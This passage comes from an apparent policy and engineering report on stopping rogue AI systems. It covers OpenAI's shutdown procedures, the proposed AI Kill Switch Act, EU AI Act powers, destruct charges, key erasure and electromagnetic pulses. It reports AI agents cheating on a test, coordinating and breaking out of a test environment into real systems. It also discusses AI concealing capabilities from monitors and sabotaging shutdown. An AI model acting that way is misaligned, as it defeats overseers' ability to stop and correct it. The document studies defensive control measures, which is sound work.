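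False alarms will put pressure on the staff who answer pages. If they got one page a day and one in ten were still unresolved after half an hour, they would pause work about 36 times a year. They can avoid a pause only by calling the alarm false, and people who approve routine prompts out of habit could start to dismiss alarms the same way.

OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the time people take to decide on and order a shutdown. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company described this work in a letter to Congress on 2 September. But that appears to be the date of Casar's follow-up, since his letter of 2 September answers a reply dated 31 August.

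In an autonomous shutdown of this kind, software triggers the kill switch. This saves time only when the monitor detects the problem, and no one can catch the monitor's mistakes before it acts. That seems a worthwhile tradeoff for an internal test, where a needless stop wastes some research time, but the choice is harder for a service with millions of users.

A fast shutdown order also requires tools that can carry it out. OpenAI is building controls that can find and halt tests by type of work, agent or task. Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials that agents need. The company says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this claim needs independent testing.

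OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The events of 7 July suggest that the decision to restart deserves at least as much care as the decision to stop, because the company had repaired the known fault without understanding what the agents had been doing.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

OpenAI's rule binds only OpenAI, which can change it at any time. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers by law to be able to stop their systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, according to U.S. House of Representatives records. The sponsors say in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that no current rule requires developers of powerful models to keep a working means of intervening.

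The U.S. House of Representatives bill covers a company only if the company operates a covered AI system or something that incorporates one, offers the technology to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. A system is covered if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Systems that a company runs or offers only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year.

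A company would have to be able to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, as well as stop the whole system. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability or moving operations that depend on it to a backup.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. First, though, the Secretary would have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

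- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down;
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

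The system can keep running until the Secretary orders a shutdown. The company then has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails and the order stands. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, less than either fine. A company earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the higher fine for a while than to shut down.

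The bill requires neither a dead-man switch nor special hardware, so a company could meet its duty entirely with software. It sets no deadline in hours for completing a shutdown, and companies would have 15 days to report an incident. If OpenAI had used all 15 days after finding evidence on 20 July that its agents were involved, the department might not have heard until 4 August. The government's power would therefore be most useful against a company that refused to stop its system, not in the first hours of an emergency.

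Lieu's office lists the Hugging Face breach among the problems the bill addresses, but the bill might not have applied to it. Broadband Breakfast points out that an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and the breach began inside a test with an unreleased model. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines one form of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The exclusion makes sense for companies that deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it, but it could also exclude breaches of real systems that happen during testing. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

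Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill, which was still in committee in late November, before the newly elected members take office on 3 January. After that, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. It has some support among Republicans. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Republican from Kentucky, backed a kill-switch requirement in October, although he opposes a moratorium on AI development. A narrower Republican proposal, the AI INSIGHT Act, would help federal agencies monitor AI agents on their own networks and shut them off if necessary, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

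### Two powers in European law

The European Union's AI Act deals with stopping AI systems in two places. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can intervene, or bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

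"Safe state" is a useful qualification that the American bill lacks. A program that ranks job applicants can safely be switched off at once, but a system that controls a chemical process may first have to hand over control to a person or a simpler controller. A dead-man switch for such a system would need to trigger that handover when a renewal failed to arrive, which would add to its run-on time.

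Article 93 concerns general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model from the EU market. Withdrawal ends supply to customers in the EU, but the company could keep running the model for customers elsewhere or in its own laboratory. The American bill would let an official order a company to stop running a model, though The Next Web describes the Commission's power as the same authority that the bill would create.

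It is also unsettled whether the AI Act applies to the July incident, because OpenAI says it never placed the main model on the market. Outsiders don't know whether the Commission has used its new power, because its AI Office publishes nothing on the subject.

| Arrangement | Who can order a stop | What stops | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's procedure | Paged staff | A test or training run | It continues, until OpenAI finishes its automatic termination |
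| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The Secretary of Homeland Security, or the company itself | The running of a covered model | It continues |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | One high-risk system | It continues |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | Supply of a model to the EU market | It stays on sale |

### Why people hesitate

Stopping a service that people use is harder than stopping a test that no customer depends on, such as the one OpenAI's staff left running in June. The June suspension of two Anthropic models cut off many customers whom the government's order did not cover, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the same concern about businesses that rely on a model the government might order shut down.

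A simple calculation shows how dependence delays a decision. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, L the harm that a stop would prevent, and C the cost of stopping. A stop is worthwhile when

p > C / L

Suppose stopping an AI system would prevent $100 million of harm. If pausing an internal test costs $100,000, a one-in-1,000 chance of real danger is enough to justify it. If shutting down a popular service costs $50 million, the chance has to be better than one in two. Early in an incident, there may not be enough evidence to show that the danger is that likely, so a careful official waits for more while the problem spreads.

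In practice, officials may not know C or even what to switch off. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. Across the runs, 50 participants played senior U.S. national security officials advising the president. They were first told of a cyberattack of unknown origin that had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

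Participants in all four runs wanted to shut down systems that might be infected, but doubted that the government could do it. They asked for ways to turn off the riskiest systems without turning off everything. They had no list of what to unplug, so they used the government's standard list of critical-infrastructure sectors instead. They also wanted estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society.

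Not knowing who was responsible made the choice harder. Participants thought an attack by China would be an act of war, whereas a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China. They therefore looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they also feared further attacks, which made them more willing to take preventive action even if it was disruptive.

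The exercise is better evidence of what officials would ask for than of how long they would hesitate. Each run lasted only two hours, the decisions had no real consequences, and 33 of the 50 participants were analysts, not current or former officials. Still, their requests were practical, and a government could meet several of them in advance by listing the systems, agreeing procedures with their owners and estimating the cost of switching each one off.

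### Deciding in advance

Making some decisions before an incident can also reduce hesitation. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides incidents into two types. For accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading when prices plunge. The breakers should be easy to reset, and should disconnect the system if they are compromised. Against an AI that is deliberately resisting control, he recommends increasingly severe measures. Higher officials would authorise each measure, and it would stay in force until they had verified that the threat was gone.

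The distinction is hard to apply in the first hour. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test, but they also coordinated and broke through security controls, so the incident had features of both types. The ladder is also slowest against a capable opponent, when speed matters most. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that recognising the type of incident is important and that his framework does not explain how. For a single data centre, it is probably sensible to let the automatic breaker act first and to classify the incident afterwards.

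At the other extreme, shutting down electricity across a country would disrupt food, water and medical care. Gruetzemacher considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for this because a false alarm would be catastrophic. But he also suggests that such a shutdown might have to go ahead by default if nobody could reach the people who control the infrastructure. That default would be a nationwide dead-man switch, which a communications failure could trigger.

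He proposes that the damage needed to justify a measure should roughly equal the damage the measure would cause. This is a reasonable guide if it refers to the harm officials expect. If they wait until the harm has happened, the shutdown will add about as much damage again.

Preparing for an outage makes it easier to order a shutdown because it lowers C. In the earlier example, if backups reduced the cost of shutting down the service from $50 million to $5 million, a 5 per cent chance of real danger would justify a shutdown. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that national leaders are more likely to authorise drastic measures in time if they know that people will still have food, medicine and power. He adds that a threat to shut systems down may deter a hostile AI only if it is credible, and that preparation makes it more credible.

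He limits this benefit to measures that people have to authorise, since circuit breakers act automatically. But somebody has to agree to install a breaker and leave it on. An owner whose customers can manage without the service for an hour can also accept a shorter renewal interval and the needless stops that come with it.

The backup has to be independent of what it replaces. If a hospital's backup is another company's model in the same data centre, cutting the power will shut down both. If the backup runs the same AI agent on a different model, the dangerous activity may continue. Paper records, trained staff or an older program that does one job are less convenient but avoid both problems. Testing the power switch requires a planned outage, which customers could also use to test their backups.

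## Explosive charges and the erasure of keys

Anyone with access can reverse a stop that leaves the chips and the weights intact. OpenAI's staff did so in good faith when they restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. An intruder who held the building or an employee whom the AI system had deceived could also close the contactors again. Destruction prevents all of these people, and the owner, from reversing the stop.

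Cutting the power already stops the computers, so destruction helps only if somebody would otherwise restart them when they shouldn't. That is unlikely while the owner controls access to the site and trusts the staff, but more likely if a hostile force is about to seize the site or the owner no longer knows which employees are acting on the AI's behalf.

### Three targets

| Target | What it prevents | What survives |
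|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Running any model on that hardware | The weights, on drives and in backups |
| Storage drives | Reading the weights at that site | The accelerators, and copies elsewhere |
| The key to encrypted weights | Reading any copy encrypted with that key | The accelerators, the drives and any unencrypted copy |

Turchin's "physical bomb" targets the computer itself. Destroying 100,000 accelerators would cost the owner $3 billion, assuming $30,000 each, and the damage would take a long time to repair. But a charge that destroyed 99 per cent of them would leave 1,000, probably enough to run several copies of a large model.

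Drives are a smaller target, but storage systems commonly spread spare copies of each file across many drives so that files survive if a few drives fail. After an incomplete blast, someone could use the surviving copies to rebuild the weights. An encryption key is only a few dozen bytes long and can be erased without force.

No public record shows how well destruct charges work in data centres. The closest evidence comes from rockets and munitions, which have carried such charges for decades.

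### Rockets

The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration defines a flight safety system as one that protects the public by bringing a vehicle's flight to a controlled end. The system may break up the vehicle or cut its thrust. Explosive charges are common on large rockets because a rocket that loses thrust keeps moving and may land on a town while its tanks are still full. Cutting power to a data centre doesn't create this danger, so the case for explosives there is weaker.

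The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required an analysis showing that each flight safety system had a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. This means the system should fail no more than once in 1,000 uses, and a worse system would produce evidence this strong at most one time in 20. The analysis had to allow for the effects of storage, transport, handling and maintenance. Draft guidance from the FAA (2025) describes newer rules with two standards, and the stricter one applies where a failure could hurt more people.

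Some rockets now determine automatically when to fire their explosive charges. A NASA official told O'Callaghan, reporting for *Aerospace America*, that a human operator typically takes three to five seconds to decide, while an autonomous system takes milliseconds. An autonomous system can also keep assessing the flight when the rocket is out of sight of ground stations.

A lost signal is hard to interpret, as two flights show. In May 2017 a safety officer ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after contact failed. The company later traced the failure to a programming error in ground equipment. In January 2018 an Ariane 5 set off in the wrong direction, passed over the town of Kourou in French Guiana and then stopped sending data. It still put its satellites into orbit, though not the planned one. A rule to destroy any rocket that lost contact would have destroyed the Ariane 5 and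 its satellites too.

### Starship's 40 seconds

SpaceX's Starship first flew with its Super Heavy booster on 20 April 2023, from Boca Chica, Texas. The FAA (2023) wrote in the letter closing the investigation that the rocket left its expected path and the autonomous system issued a destruct command, but that Starship broke up only after "an unexpected delay".

The letter doesn't give the length of the delay. O'Callaghan puts it at 40 seconds, while Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said it was nearly a minute (Fortune, 2023). Either way, the delay was far longer than the few seconds that an automatic decision saves.

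SpaceX said that all the detonators had fired as expected. Musk said that the charges took much too long to rupture the tanks, and that the denser air lower down had probably helped break up the vehicle. The falling rocket was over the Gulf of Mexico and hurt nobody. The investigation produced 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the flight safety system, and SpaceX later said it had upgraded the system.

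By SpaceX's account, the trigger worked but the destruction came late. An owner who planned to blow up a data centre could make the same mistake by confirming that every detonator fires without checking what the blast does to the equipment. To check this, the owner would have to blow up a fully equipped rack and ask specialists to try to recover data from the remains.

### Mines that are meant to expire

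Landmines kill people long after a war, so the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II*, a treaty on mines and booby-traps, limits how long some of them may last. The limits apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, and to other anti-personnel mines laid outside marked areas. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

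If 10,000 mines only just met both limits, 1,000 would remain after 30 days and 10 would still work after 120. The backup would therefore have to disable 99 of every 100 mines that had failed to self-destruct.

A mine self-deactivates when it uses up something it needs, such as its battery. This method is more fail-safe than an explosive charge, because a battery runs down by itself while a charge has to receive a working signal. The treaty allows a high failure rate for the charge because the charge is not the only safeguard. These limits are requirements for design and construction and do not show how mines have performed in the field.

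### The M85 in Lebanon

Investigators have measured how well one self-destructing munition, the Israeli M85 bomblet, works in the field. A bomblet is a small explosive that an artillery shell scatters over its target, with 49 in each shell of the version used in Lebanon. A fuze sets off the M85 on landing, and if the fuze fails, a self-destruct mechanism should set it off shortly afterwards, so it remains unexploded only if both fail.

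*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) examined sites in southern Lebanon that Israel had shelled in 2006. Colin King was a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Ove Dullum worked for Norway's defence research establishment, and Grethe Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines.

| Source of the figure | Share of bomblets left unexploded |
|---|---|
| British commanders' assumption, Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% |
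| Norwegian tests, 2006 | 1.11% (104 of 9,408) |
| Tests of British stock, 2005 | 2.3% |
| Three sites in Lebanon, 2006 | At least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

Many states that held the M85 claimed a failure rate below 1 per cent, about a tenth of the rate at these sites. The sites were not a random sample, because clearance teams had reported them for containing unexploded bomblets, and a site where every bomblet had exploded would have been left out. At another site, a clearance organisation estimated a rate of 1.5 to 3 per cent but recommended a fuller search. On the other hand, King and colleagues excluded shells that had failed to open properly, and the ground and weather were favourable for detonation. They did not claim to have measured an average for the whole war, but their evidence is strong enough to reject the claimed rate as a guide to performance in combat.

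Common-cause failure explains some of the duds. The self-destruct mechanism works only on an armed bomblet, and damage as the bomblets left the shell often prevented arming, so a single fault disabled both the fuze and its backup. This doesn't explain all of the failures, since about half of the unexploded bomblets that the investigators analysed had armed.

The buyers had also learned little about the backup from the tests, which took place on hard ground, where the fuze usually works and the self-destruct mechanism is not needed. If the fuze worked 98 per cent of the time, for example, a test of 9,408 bomblets would test the backup only about 190 times.

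Equipment in a data centre is under far less physical stress than equipment in an artillery shell, so the 10 per cent figure doesn't apply there, but the reasons for the failures might. If a destruct charge shared its wiring with the power switch, the two would fail together, and an owner who tested only the switch would not discover that the charge had failed.

Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) accompanied the study's reissue after Lithuania left the treaty banning cluster munitions. The organisation, which campaigns against these weapons, maintains that no newer model changes the main conclusions.

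### Three thousand trials without a failure

An owner who wanted to show by testing alone that a charge met the rocket standard would need a very large number of charges. Suppose the true chance of failure is p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95 per cent confidence, that chance has to be 5 per cent or less:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

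For p = 0.001, n must be at least 2,995, which is also the figure King and colleagues give. One failure raises the minimum to 4,742 trials, and two raise it to 6,294.

| Trials in a row without a failure | Failure rate the owner can rule out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% or more |
| 59 | 5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

A device that fails one time in four could still pass ten demonstrations in a row. A good device could also fail the 2,995-trial test. A charge that failed only once in 10,000 uses would have about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in that many trials.

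Firing a charge uses it up, so the owner can never test the one installed in the building. The owner has to fire others from the same batch and assume that the installed one is like them, although it may have spent years in a warm room while electricians worked around it. Rocket makers have the same problem, which is why the American rule calls for predicted reliability. They test parts, inspect circuits and calculate a figure for the whole system. Starship's delay suggests that such a calculation can miss cases where every detonator works but the charges don't do enough damage.

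The formula for hidden faults gives a rough estimate of the risk of not testing. A charge with the same fault rate as the contactors that sat untested for ten years would have an average chance of about 4.4 per cent of failing to fire, ten times the chance of failure for a contactor that an engineer tests every year. Technicians can reduce this risk by checking the timer and the wiring with the charge disconnected, but these checks do not cover the explosive itself.

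As with the contactors, the risk that at least one fails grows with the number of charges. If a building had 200 charges that each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, and failures were independent, there would be about an 18 per cent chance that at least one failed to fire.

### Making the weights unreadable

Cryptographic erasure destroys data by destroying the key that decrypts it. For a model, it would work like this:

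1. The owner generates a random key and encrypts the weights before writing them to any drive.
2. A hardware security module, the same kind of protected device that could sign chip licences, stores the key.
3. When approved servers start up, the module lets them decrypt the weights into their working memory.
4. To destroy the stored model, the module overwrites the key.

The encrypted file is still on the drives, but it is useless without the key. A typical key is 256 bits long, which allows about 10^77 possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 10^51 years, on average, to find the right one.

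Erasing the key is also fast, because the key takes up only 32 bytes. Overwriting a model with a trillion weights, which fills a terabyte at one byte each, would take more than eight minutes on a drive that writes 2 gigabytes a second. Erasing the key also disables every backup that relies on it, including backups in other buildings that no explosive could reach.

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats erasing keys as an ordinary way to dispose of data. The July 2025 draft of its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". The qualification is appropriate because a more determined opponent may find a key that a casual thief would miss.

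The final version, released in September 2025, covers more types of key and clarifies when owners may rely on keys managed outside the storage device (NIST, 2025). For erasing keys, it refers to the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, where the term for this is "zeroisation".

NIST's standard for security modules, FIPS 140-3, is based on the same international standard. At the highest of its four levels, a module must detect an attempt to break through its casing from any direction and immediately erase its unprotected keys. This makes the module a self-destruct device that doesn't need anyone to notice a theft or give an order.

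A module can also keep the key in memory that needs constant power, so that the key disappears when the module's battery runs out or somebody disconnects it. This is similar to the backup in some landmines, which disables the mine when its battery runs out.

Key erasure also largely avoids the testing problem. A module survives the erasure and can accept a new key, so an engineer can load a dummy key, erase it and check the result as often as necessary. At one trial a minute, 2,995 trials would take just over two days. The engineer could run them on the same module that will guard the real key. Passing would show that the module erases its own copy of the key, but not that no other copies exist.

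### What erasing a key leaves behind

The most obvious gap is that erasing a key doesn't affect copies saved without encryption or encrypted with another key. Developers save intermediate versions of a model during training, and they also make copies for testing and smaller versions that cost less to run. A company that can't list all its copies, like OpenAI when it overlooked a saved version in July, can't be sure it has destroyed them.

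The weights are also unprotected while the model runs, because accelerators need them decrypted in working memory. Erasing the stored key doesn't stop a model that is already running, and the AI system itself, or someone who controls the servers, could write the decrypted weights to a new file. The owner therefore also has to cut the power, using a switch placed after the backup batteries so that they can't keep the servers running. Working memory usually loses its contents within seconds or minutes of losing power. If a contactor sticks closed, the servers on that line stay powered and keep the decrypted weights in memory, even after the key is erased.

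An owner who has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model won't want its existence to depend on one module that could break or be set off by an earthquake. The owner can sensibly keep a backup key somewhere safe, but anyone who obtains that key can undo the erasure.

Splitting the key reduces the conflict. A standard technique divides a key into five shares so that any three can rebuild it and any two reveal nothing. To destroy the key, the owner has to erase at least three shares. If each holder independently has a 90 per cent chance of carrying out an order to erase, the chance of success is about 99 per cent. With one key and one complete backup, both must be erased, and the chance of success is 81 per cent.

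Like quorum signing, splitting the key also protects against accidental loss. Both benefits assume that the holders fail independently, and an order to erase works only if nobody has already copied the shares. The whole key is also reassembled, at least briefly, whenever the servers need it, and no later order would erase a copy made then.

### Devices that cannot be undone

When a missed renewal cuts the power, the owner loses some hours of work. If it also erased the only key, an operator who missed one hourly renewal in 1,000 would lose the model after about six weeks on average. Destruction therefore has to be much harder to trigger by mistake than a shutdown.

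Explosives make a mistake even more dangerous, because technicians work near the racks day and night and one accidental detonation could kill someone. As a hypothetical illustration, if each of 200 charges had a 1 in 100,000 chance of going off by accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident would be about 1 in 500 a year, or 2 per cent over a decade.

Detonating a charge deliberately is dangerous too. In 2011, U.S. Air Force officers at Vandenberg blew up an unarmed Minuteman missile that was flying inland. A former commander told O'Callaghan that the officers couldn't confirm whether anyone was below. Data centre staff would have to evacuate the building first, and if that took ten minutes, the detonation would be delayed by that long. Cutting the power immediately removes most of the urgency to detonate.

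Charges that fail to explode stay dangerous. Norwegian researchers put 133 unexploded, unarmed bomblets in cement mixers to imitate rough handling, and 32 exploded, though the researchers had expected none to. Data-centre charges would have a different design, but after a partial blast somebody would still have to go in and deal with the unexploded ones.

American federal law is another obstacle. It requires a licence or permit to acquire explosives and sets minimum distances between stored explosives and occupied buildings. A private company would probably struggle to get approval for permanent charges in a staffed data centre. Erasing a key needs no such permit, but automatic erasure could breach the AI Kill Switch Act's proposed duty to preserve the weights after an emergency order.

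People may also refuse to use a device they have installed. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket veered off course just after lift-off and crashed near a village. The Chinese government reported six deaths, while independent reports suggest hundreds. Wayne Eleazer, a retired U.S. Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that the rocket carried a destruct system but that China chose not to fire it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. Eleazer was describing another country's decision as an outsider, but the motive he gives is plausible.

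The reluctance is partly rational. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, r the chance that someone would restart the system after a power cut, L the harm a restart would cause, and C the cost of destruction. If destruction reliably prevented the restart, it would be worthwhile when

p × r × L > C

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the model is dangerous and a 5 per cent chance that it will be restarted, and that restarting a dangerous model would cause $100 billion of harm. Destruction would then prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm. That doesn't justify destroying $3 billion of accelerators, but it would justify erasing the key to a model that cost $500 million to train, provided no other copy existed.

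Withholding the key is milder than erasing it and could achieve much of the same result. If the security module is at another site, its keepers can preserve the key but refuse to release it after a power cut. An intruder in the data centre would then have working accelerators but encrypted weights that nobody there could read. The weights would still exist as evidence, and the owner could restore access after a false alarm. Erasure would be necessary only if someone might deceive the keepers, force them to cooperate or steal the module, and tamper-triggered deletion already partly covers theft.

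## Electromagnetic pulse

An electromagnetic pulse is a short burst of electric and magnetic fields that can disrupt or ruin electronics without a blast. Turchin suggested one as a form of his "physical bomb". It seems cleaner than using explosives, since nobody would have to deal with unexploded charges among the server racks.

An owner could install a machine that sends a pulse across a room or a building as a self-destruct device for one data centre. A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) instead comes from a nuclear explosion far above the ground and reaches everything below it, out to the horizon. Only a government with nuclear weapons could cause one, and it would hit hospitals and water pumps as well as the accelerators.

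### From field to voltage

Engineers measure an electric field in volts per metre. When a pulse passes a piece of metal, the field pushes electric charge along it. For a short conductor that lies along the field, the voltage between the two ends is roughly:

voltage = field strength × length

The usual figure for the strongest field at ground level from a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) is 50,000 volts per metre. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) writes that a one-centimetre conductor in such a field would pick up 500 volts. He draws heavily on *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)* by Savage, Gilbert and Radasky (2010), which gives about 5,000 volts for a ten-centimetre conductor. Computer circuits normally work at a few volts or less.

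Longer cables generally pick up more, so the cables attached to a machine usually matter more than the wiring inside it. Direction and height matter too. Savage and colleagues calculated that nuclear bursts over the United States would induce an average of 380 to 780 volts in a 100-metre cable lying on the ground, depending on the height of the burst, and 1,200 to 4,000 volts in a vertical cable only 4 metres long. The vertical cable picks up more because the ground weakens the horizontal part of the field but can strengthen the vertical part.

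These voltages can cause an upset or permanent damage. In an upset, false signals crash the machine or corrupt its data, but it works again after a restart. A pulse lasting 50 billionths of a second spans about 85 clock cycles of an accelerator like the H100, long enough to corrupt a calculation. Permanent damage occurs when the current melts or breaks part of a circuit.

An electromagnetic pulse needs little energy to damage electronics. Savage and colleagues' example pulse delivers about 0.11 joules per square metre, roughly enough to lift an apple 11 centimetres. But the parts of a chip are so small that a fraction of this energy could destroy one if it all reached the same spot.

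A pulse may open a path for current straight across the power supply, and the machine's own electricity then burns out the parts along that path. Equipment is therefore more vulnerable when it is running. If there were any warning of a pulse, Savage and colleagues would turn equipment off and, better still, disconnect it from long cables.

### What shielding leaves

A closed metal box keeps most of a pulse out. Engineers express the reduction in decibels, and every 20 decibels cuts the field to a tenth:

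field inside = field outside / 10^(decibels / 20)

| Shielding | Field left from 50,000 volts per metre | Voltage in a ten-centimetre conductor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 volts per metre | 5,000 volts |
| 20 decibels | 5,000 volts per metre | 500 volts |
| 40 decibels | 500 volts per metre | 50 volts |
| 60 decibels | 50 volts per metre | 5 volts |
| 80 decibels | 5 volts per metre | 0.5 volts |

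A building with metal siding and no windows provides about 20 decibels of shielding, according to government guidelines that Vermeer cites, while masonry and concrete provide less. Many data centres are windowless and metal-clad, and the servers' metal cases add some protection. With only 20 decibels of shielding, 500 volts would remain in a short wire, which could still do damage. Shielding of 80 decibels would reduce this to half a volt, which would probably be harmless.

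Much stronger shielding requires an almost unbroken metal shell. Doors need conductive seals, and the seams between metal plates need welding and testing because they can leak.

Cables are often a bigger problem, because a metal wire that enters the building can carry voltage it picked up outside past the shield. A surge protector at the point of entry reduces this by diverting high voltages to the ground or blocking them. Optical fibre avoids the problem if the cable contains no metal, since glass doesn't conduct electricity.

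### Pulses into a computer's sockets

Savage and colleagues also report tests their company, Metatech, ran for a U.S. congressional commission on pulse attacks. The testers sent fast pulses into one socket at a time while the equipment was running and raised the voltage until something failed or they reached the limit of their test apparatus.

| Equipment | Result |
|---|---|
| Serial ports on a desktop computer | Permanent damage at 750 volts |
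| Small network switch | Stopped at 2,000 to 2,500 volts, and recovered after a power reset |
| Network ports on the computer | Stopped at 4,500 to 5,000 volts, and recovered after a restart |
| Telephone modem in the computer | No failure up to 8,000 volts |
| Industrial controller in a plastic case | First permanent damage at 1,000 volts |
| Electronic relay for power lines, with surge protection | Stopped at 3,200 volts, with no permanent damage up to the limit of the tests |

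The weakest socket on the computer failed at less than a tenth of the voltage that the modem survived. Longer pulses, which long cables can produce, did more harm. One pulse lasting 50 microseconds damaged a socket on the well-protected relay at a few hundred volts.

These results may understate the effect of a real pulse, which would reach every socket at once. The equipment tested is now more than 20 years old and included no accelerators. The testers also did not use a radiating source, so the results show what happens once a voltage reaches a socket, but not how much voltage a local source would induce in a rack of servers.

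Calculation can't fill that gap. Savage and colleagues say that attempts to predict when a system will fail have often been wrong by more than a factor of ten, and have seldom identified the part that fails. Age and wear can also change when a system fails. To find out what a pulse would do to a particular model of accelerator, an owner would have to buy some and try to destroy them.

### A pulse source beside the racks

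A local source inside the building would bypass the shielding of the outer walls, but not that of the server cases. The pulse would also weaken with distance, roughly in inverse proportion for a small source in open air, so a field of 50,000 volts per metre at one metre would fall to 5,000 at ten metres and 500 at a hundred. In a data hall, rows of metal racks would block the pulse in some places and reflect it in others, leaving some machines dead, some crashed and some undamaged.

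The crashed machines would be a particular problem because they might restart by themselves. Damage can also be invisible, or show up only when someone uses the affected function, so the owner would have to check each accelerator to find out how many still worked.

The weights might also survive. A pulse could burn out a storage drive's control circuits but leave its memory chips readable, and a specialist might then recover the data.

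A pulse is also hard to combine with the power switch. An owner should cut the power first, because that stops the computation immediately, but machines that are off are harder to damage. Firing the pulse first would leave the AI system running until the pulse fired, and might disable the switch. If the pulse froze the timer while it was still supplying current to the contactors, they would stay closed and keep the power on. A strong field can also trigger an unintended action. Savage and colleagues mention a case in which radar signals made a missile on a fighter aircraft on a carrier's deck respond as if it had received a command to fire.

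| | Cutting the power after the batteries | Erasing the key | Firing a local pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running computation | Stops if the contactors open | Continues | May stop, perhaps only until a restart |
| Accelerators | Survive | Survive | Some fail permanently |
| Stored weights | Survive | Unreadable, unless another copy or key exists | May survive |
| Full test | Needs a planned outage | Cheap and repeatable | Destroys equipment |

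A pulse seems the worst of the three options for an owner who already controls the building. Cutting the power stops the AI system more reliably, and erasing the key protects the weights better. A pulse might be useful if the owner couldn't use explosives and wanted to ruin the accelerators before an intruder seized them, but the intruder would probably still get many working chips.

### A nuclear burst above the atmosphere

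A nuclear explosion in space sends out gamma rays, which carry about 0.1 per cent of its energy. Between about 40 and 20 kilometres above the ground, the air is dense enough for the rays to knock electrons off its molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and their movement acts like the current in a radio antenna, sending a pulse down to the ground.

The pulse has three parts. Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, gives typical strengths for each.

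| Part | Strength | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| E1, which peaks within billionths of a second | 50,000 volts per metre at the worst place on the ground | Disrupts or damages electronics |
| E2, which follows | 100 volts per metre | Resembles a nearby lightning strike |
| E3, the slowest and longest | Tens of volts per kilometre at the worst place on the ground | Drives currents through long power lines |

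E3 is about a million times weaker per metre than E1, but it acts along the whole length of a power line. At 20 volts per kilometre, a 200-kilometre line would have 4,000 volts along it. E3 can damage large transformers and make the grid's voltage collapse.

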